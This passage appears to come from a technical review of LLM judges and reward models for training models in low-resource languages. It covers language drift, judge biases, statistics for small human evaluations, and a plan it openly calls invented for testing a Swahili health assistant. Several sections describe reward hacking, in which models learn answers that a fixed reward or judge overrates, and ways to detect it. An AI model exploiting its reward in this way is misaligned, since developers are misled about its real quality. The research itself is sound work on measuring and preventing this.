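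Qwen2.5-1.5B kept reasoning in Ukrainian but switched from Thai to English, with the share of Thai words falling from 87.2% to 8.3%. It switched from Korean only when the researchers added harder problems. Both models kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese. English reasoning solved more problems, so GRPO reinforced it whenever the model used it. Adding a reward for staying in the right language almost completely prevented the switch from Ukrainian, but modestly reduced accuracy.

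The labels in this experiment were checked answers, so wrong labels didn't cause the drift. The reward didn't depend on the language of the reasoning. A majority-vote reward doesn't either, so it would probably allow the same drift.

The study identified languages by their script. This works for Thai, but it can't distinguish Swahili or Yoruba from English, and it would miss a change from Ukrainian to Russian because both use Cyrillic. Developers working in those languages would need a language detector, which would bring the errors described earlier.

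### English-like phrasing and standard dialects

A model can also become more English-like without leaving the target language. Zhang and colleagues looked for the features behind GPT-4o's preference for machine-translated text. They found that LLM judges chose the machine-translated version more often when its internal representation was closer to that of English text, and when it was easier to predict from an English translation. A model could increase both features a little in every round. But the researchers didn't train a model on these judgments, so the claim that a training loop would amplify the preference is an inference.

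They did train a less biased judge, which learns to store the features linked to translation in a separate part of its representation and ignore that part when judging. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, this reduced the preference for machine-translated text by 56% to 80% on average across three datasets. In the toy calculation, that would be like lowering the feature's correlation with the score.

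A model could plausibly drift towards a standard dialect for a similar reason. LLM judges gave high scores to Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic, so training on those scores would do little to keep the model writing in the dialect. A majority-vote reward would favour whichever form the model already writes most often. A limited search found no measurements of this drift during training.

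### A Norwegian model that stayed fluent

Drift isn't inevitable, even when the judge writes the language badly. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained extensively on Norwegian text. They taught it to follow instructions with 1,000 English examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers. The judge was Mistral Nemo, which wrote poor Norwegian.

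Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. The trained model won 91.8% of comparisons against its judge, counting ties as half a win. It won 67.5% against a version that had learned from machine-translated answers instead.

In a longer run with a different judge, an automatic fluency score rose from 87.5% to around 93% in the first 50 steps and stayed there. The score was lower at the start because the English examples had led the model to answer some Norwegian prompts in English. The judge's instructions called for a heavy penalty on English answers, and the model soon stopped giving them. The reward in the Ukrainian experiment had no such penalty, and that model shifted toward English.

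Samuel and colleagues also trained models with eight different judges and found almost no correlation (0.067) between a judge's fluency and that of the model it trained. But all eight models scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, so there was little variation to explain. The researchers suggest that each model stayed fluent because it trained only on its own fluent answers. Translating the 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before the first stage did more harm than any of the judges, lowering final fluency from 94.2% to 91.0%. Methods that train on a model's translated English answers, such as Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, carry this risk in every round.

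The Norwegian result probably won't carry over to Maasai. There isn't a comparable amount of Maasai text to build a fluent starting model, and a model that often writes unnatural sentences gives the judge more chances to reinforce them. The Norwegian judge also had an English reference answer for every prompt, which helped it judge content.

### What stopped the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the plain loop, Llama 3 performed best after one round, and Yang and colleagues saw length-controlled win rates fall in several languages in their second round. Shafayat and colleagues found the right stopping point using correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so any of those tests could have been used to decide when to stop. In many low-resource languages, a developer could collect 170 exam questions with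 known answers. For open-ended answers, native speakers would have to compare saved versions of the model.

Two of their other remedies need no correct answers. One uses the original model's majority votes as fixed labels, which kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues are less positive about fixed labels, which in their tests were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the correct update. The other remedy is to train only on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities, which prevented collapse through three passes over the data. In a language the model handles poorly, a large majority may be a weaker sign that the answer is right.

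Labels from an external reward model can improve a weak model far more than its own labels do. When Wang and colleagues replaced Llama 2's labels with external ones, its accuracy after two rounds was 59.35% instead of 40.08%. The reward model also had the correct answers to the training questions, so this gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect in Yoruba.

A fixed judge can still be exploited, as the MetricX experiment showed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing, where the reward model's score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually fell. In their remedy, a language model reads recent answers during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. Training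 then stayed useful for longer and gave better results. In a low-resource language, this would work only if that language model could recognise the bad habits.

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy, because they would measure the quality of the answers the model is writing now. None of these experiments added new human preferences between rounds, so we don't know how many labels a loop would need, or how often, even in English.

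## How can a reward be tested before a model is trained on it?

A few hundred judgments by native speakers can show whether a reward picks the better answer more often than chance, and can expose its larger biases. They usually can't show which of two decent rewards is better. Adding automatic scores can make a few judgments slightly more informative, but this probably helps least in low-resource languages, where the scores track quality poorly. Tests that don't require speakers can rule a reward out, but a reward that passes them isn't necessarily safe to train on.

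### What a few hundred judgments can establish

Suppose speakers choose the better answer in n pairs, and a developer counts how often the reward makes the same choice. The 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

When a reward's accuracy is near 50%, a test on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a test on 400 pairs has a margin of about 5. To have an 80% chance of showing that a reward beats guessing, a developer needs about 50 pairs if the reward's true accuracy is 70%, 190 if it is 60% and 780 if it is 55%.

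Comparing two rewards, or a single judge with a vote of several, takes more data than testing one. If each reward is right about 70% of the time and the developer tests them on separate sets of 300 pairs, the difference between them has a margin of error of 7 points. Testing both on the same 300 pairs is better, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 60 pairs, the margin is 5 points. A split of 35 to 25 would be a difference of about 3 points, too small to show which reward is better.

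The pairs should be the kind that training will use, with two answers by the starting model to the same prompt. If DPO will train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers, speakers should judge those two. Each pair should have its own prompt, because pairs that share a prompt provide less information. If prompts repeat, the margin of error has to allow for it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare comments in scientific reviews, did this by recalculating its result 10,000 times on random samples of whole papers rather than single comments.

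A developer who can collect 300 judgments could have one speaker judge each of 300 pairs or three speakers judge each of 100. Suppose speakers are right 80% of the time, the reward is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Single judgments would then agree with the reward 62% of the time on average, 12 points above chance, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. Majority votes would agree with it 66% of the time, 16 points above chance, with a margin of error of 9.3 points. Single judgments on more pairs are therefore better for showing that a reward is more accurate than guessing, though a second speaker should judge some of the pairs so that the developer can estimate how reliable the speakers are.

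Testing a judge on the same pairs that a developer used to improve its prompt will make it look better than it is. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tuned a judge on 540 examples that included Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, then labelled 108 separate examples after finalising the prompt. The labellers spoke Czech or Slovak, not Upper Sorbian. They could check facts because the languages are similar, but they wouldn't be able to judge whether a text sounds natural.

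### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Some judges pass or fail each answer instead of comparing two. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that such a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The first section's equation for faulty checkers, solved for the true share of good answers, corrects the judge's observed pass rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

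*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting a judge's pass rate with a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 70% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 60%. Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

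The correction applies to the whole set of answers and doesn't correct individual labels. In the example, 54 of every 70 answers that pass are good, so if a developer trained on all the answers that passed, 23% of them would be bad.

The corrected pass rate can also be less precise than one based on speakers' labels alone. The correction divides errors in the estimated rates by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.5 here and close to zero for a weak judge. With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set, the corrected 60% has a margin of about 10 points, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other answers. If speakers had labelled 200 random answers instead, the pass rate from their labels would have had a margin of 7 points.

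According to Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction beats using the human labels directly only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, assuming that half the answers are good and that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones. None of the seven judges they tested reached that level on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task. The judges in *TukaBench* agreed with African-language speakers about 65% to 70% of the time on average, which suggests that most developers working in such languages should use the speakers' labels directly.

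### Why error rates from English can't be reused

A judge's error rates can change with the model it is judging, even within English, which limits how many labels the correction can save. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the same exam questions, and calculated sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each judge and model in each subject. On biology, the Mistral Large judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, barely better than guessing. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. On mathematics, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

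Using the same error rates for both models can therefore reverse their ranking. In one of Fiedler's tests, the worse model ranked higher with high confidence after the correction.

Error rates can also differ between languages. The reward model that passed 23% of answers in English and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian can't have had the same error rates in both. If the Swahili judge in the example had a specificity of 0.9 in English instead of 0.6, correcting its observed rate of 70% with the English figure would give 75%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected rate. The checklist for researchers in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* therefore includes a confidence estimate for each language.

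### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered evaluation is usually a better way to use a judge's scores. Suppose a developer wants to know how much better a model became after training. A judge scores the old and new answers to 1,000 Swahili prompts, and speakers score both answers for 200 of them. The estimate is

gain = λ × (judge's average gain on the other 800) + average of (speakers' gain − λ × judge's gain) on the 200

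where λ sets how much the judge counts. If the judge sees a gain of 6 points on the 800 prompts and 5 on the 200, while speakers see a gain of 2 on the 200, then λ = 0.5 gives 3 + (2 − 2.5) = 2.5 points. Any generosity that the judge shows equally in both sets cancels out. The data determine the best λ, which is close to zero for a useless judge, so the estimate falls back on the speakers.

With ample automatic scores, n human labels are worth about

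n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's and the speakers' gains on individual prompts. That is 2.8n at r = 0.8, 1.3n at 0.5, 1.1n at 0.3 and 1.01n at 0.1. The share of labels saved is r².

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calculated this saving for dozens of translation metrics on older WMT data. The table shows the best metric in each language pair, alongside CometKiwi and chrF.

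| Language pair | Best metric | Labels saved by best metric | By CometKiwi | By chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| English–German | MetricX | 15.5% | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| English–Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Czech–Ukrainian | MetricX | 12.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

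Even the largest saving only makes 100 labels as useful as 123 would otherwise be. The savings are small because metrics predict the difference between two translations of a sentence less well than they predict each translation's score. In Czech–Ukrainian, the average correlation across metrics was 0.25 for differences and 0.43 for single scores. CometKiwi was the best metric in English–Chinese, but in Czech–Ukrainian it saved less than a third as much as chrF. Because the best metric varies by language and none of the six pairs involves a low-resource language, a developer can't use this table to choose a metric for Yoruba.

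The main benefit of adding human labels to a model's scores is a more accurate margin of error. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone, the intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels raised that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone.

With few human labels, a permutation test is also safer than this method's standard significance test. In simulations with 20 labels, the standard test found a difference between two equally good systems in up to 12% of cases, when it should have done so in 5%. The permutation test stayed near 5%. It randomly swaps the two systems on some prompts, recalculates the difference between them, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a gain as large as the observed one.

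Prediction-powered evaluation needs human labels on the answers of the model under test, so a developer can't reuse old labels. Fiedler found this method more stable than the pass-rate correction when the judge was poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found it more efficient.

### Tests with deliberately damaged answers

A developer can test a reward without help from speakers of the language by damaging good answers and checking whether their scores fall. *BabelJudge* (2026) cuts off the last sentences, shuffles the sentences, changes numbers, removes names, or repeats sentences as padding. Padding makes an answer longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

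Simple programs can make these changes in many languages, but not in all. A program that finds names by their capital letters won't work in Amharic, Bhojpuri or Tibetan, whose scripts have no capitals. The changes are also crude. A Swahili judge could pass all five tests and still miss the swap of *kabla* (before) for *baada* (after). A speaker can list such swaps in an hour, and a program can apply them to hundreds of sentences. For a QE metric, a developer can also pair each translation with the wrong source sentence. If the scores barely fall, the metric isn't measuring whether the meanings match.

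Language models can produce subtler damage. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had a model rewrite good texts at six levels of damage, from a faithful paraphrase to a fluent text with entirely wrong facts. They ranked metrics by how closely their scores followed the damage levels, then compared this ranking with one based on human scores. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that damaged texts can replace human scores for choosing a metric.

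Some correlations were above 0.9 for question answering in Czech and Slovak, but correlations were much lower for translation into African languages. When two Llama models wrote the damaged texts, correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 for English–Hausa and from 0.45 to 0.52 for Xhosa–Zulu. Qwen 3 30B did worse, and its rankings were almost unrelated to the human rankings in both pairs (Kendall's τ from −0.06 to 0.11).

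Eigler and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to the models' weak command of these languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because correlations were similarly low for English–Czech translation, from 0.28 to 0.49. In Hausa, the metrics that compare words or characters all had correlations with human scores between 0.15 and 0.20, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

Damage tests can also make a metric look better than it is. One version of chrF correlated at 0.37 with the damage levels in Hausa but only at 0.20 with human scores of real translations. The graded-translation test described earlier was too easy in the same way.

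Both kinds of damage test cover only the errors that someone thought to include. They won't show whether a reward gives high scores to stiff phrasing, the wrong dialect or advice that doesn't suit where the user lives. A model that writes poor Hausa may introduce errors even into paraphrases meant to be faithful, and a judge from the same model family may miss them. A developer should therefore use these tests to reject rewards, then ask speakers of the language to check those that pass.

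### Repeating the tests during training

A reward's measured accuracy becomes a less reliable guide as training changes the model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, for trained reward models, even unlimited preference data on the starting model's answers may not prevent this.

Using old error rates can then produce a false gain. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 60%, but the model learns to write bad answers that the Swahili judge accepts more often, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The observed pass rate rises from 70% to 74%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 68%, which is 8 points above the true rate.

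*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows how to check whether a model is inflating its reward during training when the right answers are known. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct, and compared the average reward with the true accuracy throughout. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the model hadn't found a way to inflate it. For open-ended Swahili answers, speakers would have to judge the answers themselves at a few points during training.

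Between those points, a developer can watch for warning signs automatically. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between evaluators, and answers with unusually high rewards that other checks don't support. It also recommends recording every prompt, threshold and scaling rule, since they are all part of the reward.

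One of the evaluators should come from a different family than the reward, because related metrics share errors, as the translation experiments showed. Even an independent grader can miss a problem that is obvious to a reader. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a separate model gave high ratings to a policy that opened 94% of its answers with the same line. A program that counts repeated lines would have caught this in any language. The study also found that higher accuracy on familiar data didn't necessarily make a reward model better for training, which is another reason to test on new answers.

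### A test plan for Swahili

Suppose a team wants to train a Swahili health assistant with DPO, using an LLM judge to label preference pairs, and has a budget of 400 judgments. The results below are invented.

The team first tests the judges without using any of the 400 judgments. A speaker of the language lists 30 word swaps that reverse the meaning of advice, such as *kabla* (before) for *baada* (after) and *jana* (yesterday) for *kesho* (tomorrow). The team also tries padded answers, empty answers and answers in English. It drops any judge that often prefers the damaged version, and adds a language check to the reward regardless of the results. It then divides the 400 judgments as follows.

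| Stage | Judgments | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a judge and write its prompt | 60 | Drop clearly weak judges, then fix the prompt |
| Test the judge on 150 new pairs | 200 (a second speaker judges 50 of the pairs) | Train only if the judge agrees with the first speaker on at least 87 pairs |
| Compare old and new answers halfway through training | 40 | Stop if speakers prefer the old answer in 27 or more |
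| Compare old and new answers after training | 100 | Report the result with its margin |

In the second stage, the judge agrees with the first speaker on 102 of the 150 pairs, or 68%, which is clearly better than chance given the margin of error of 7.5 points. The two speakers also agree on 68% of their shared pairs (34 of 50). If the speakers are equally good and make independent mistakes, each is right about 80% of the time, and so is the judge. This estimate is rough because the speakers share only 50 pairs.

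The team then looks at the 48 pairs on which the judge and the first speaker disagreed. The judge chose the longer answer in 34 of them. If length made no difference and speakers preferred the longer answer about half the time, the expected number would be 24, and a gap this large would be unlikely by chance. A model could learn to exploit this bias in training, so the team builds its DPO pairs only from answers of similar length. The team would do the same analysis for English loanwords or any other feature that speakers complain about.

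During training, the team checks every 50 steps for longer answers, repeated openings and wrong-language output. It also has a judge from another company score the answers. At the halfway point, speakers compare 40 pairs of old and new answers. This sample can reveal only a severe decline, since its margin of error is about 15 points. The speakers prefer the old answer in 17 of the 40 pairs, so training continues.

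After training, speakers see old and new answers to 100 new prompts in random order, without knowing which is which. They prefer the new answer in 58 cases, with a margin of error of 10 points, so this could be chance. The outside judge picks the new answer in 69 of the same 100 cases and in 70% of 2,000 others. If its choices correlate at 0.4 with the speakers', prediction-powered evaluation gives a win rate of 58.4% with a margin of 8.9 points, or roughly 49% to 67%. The team should report that range instead of the judge's 70%. Another 100 speaker judgments with the same results would narrow the range to about 52% to 65%, enough to show that speakers prefer the new model.
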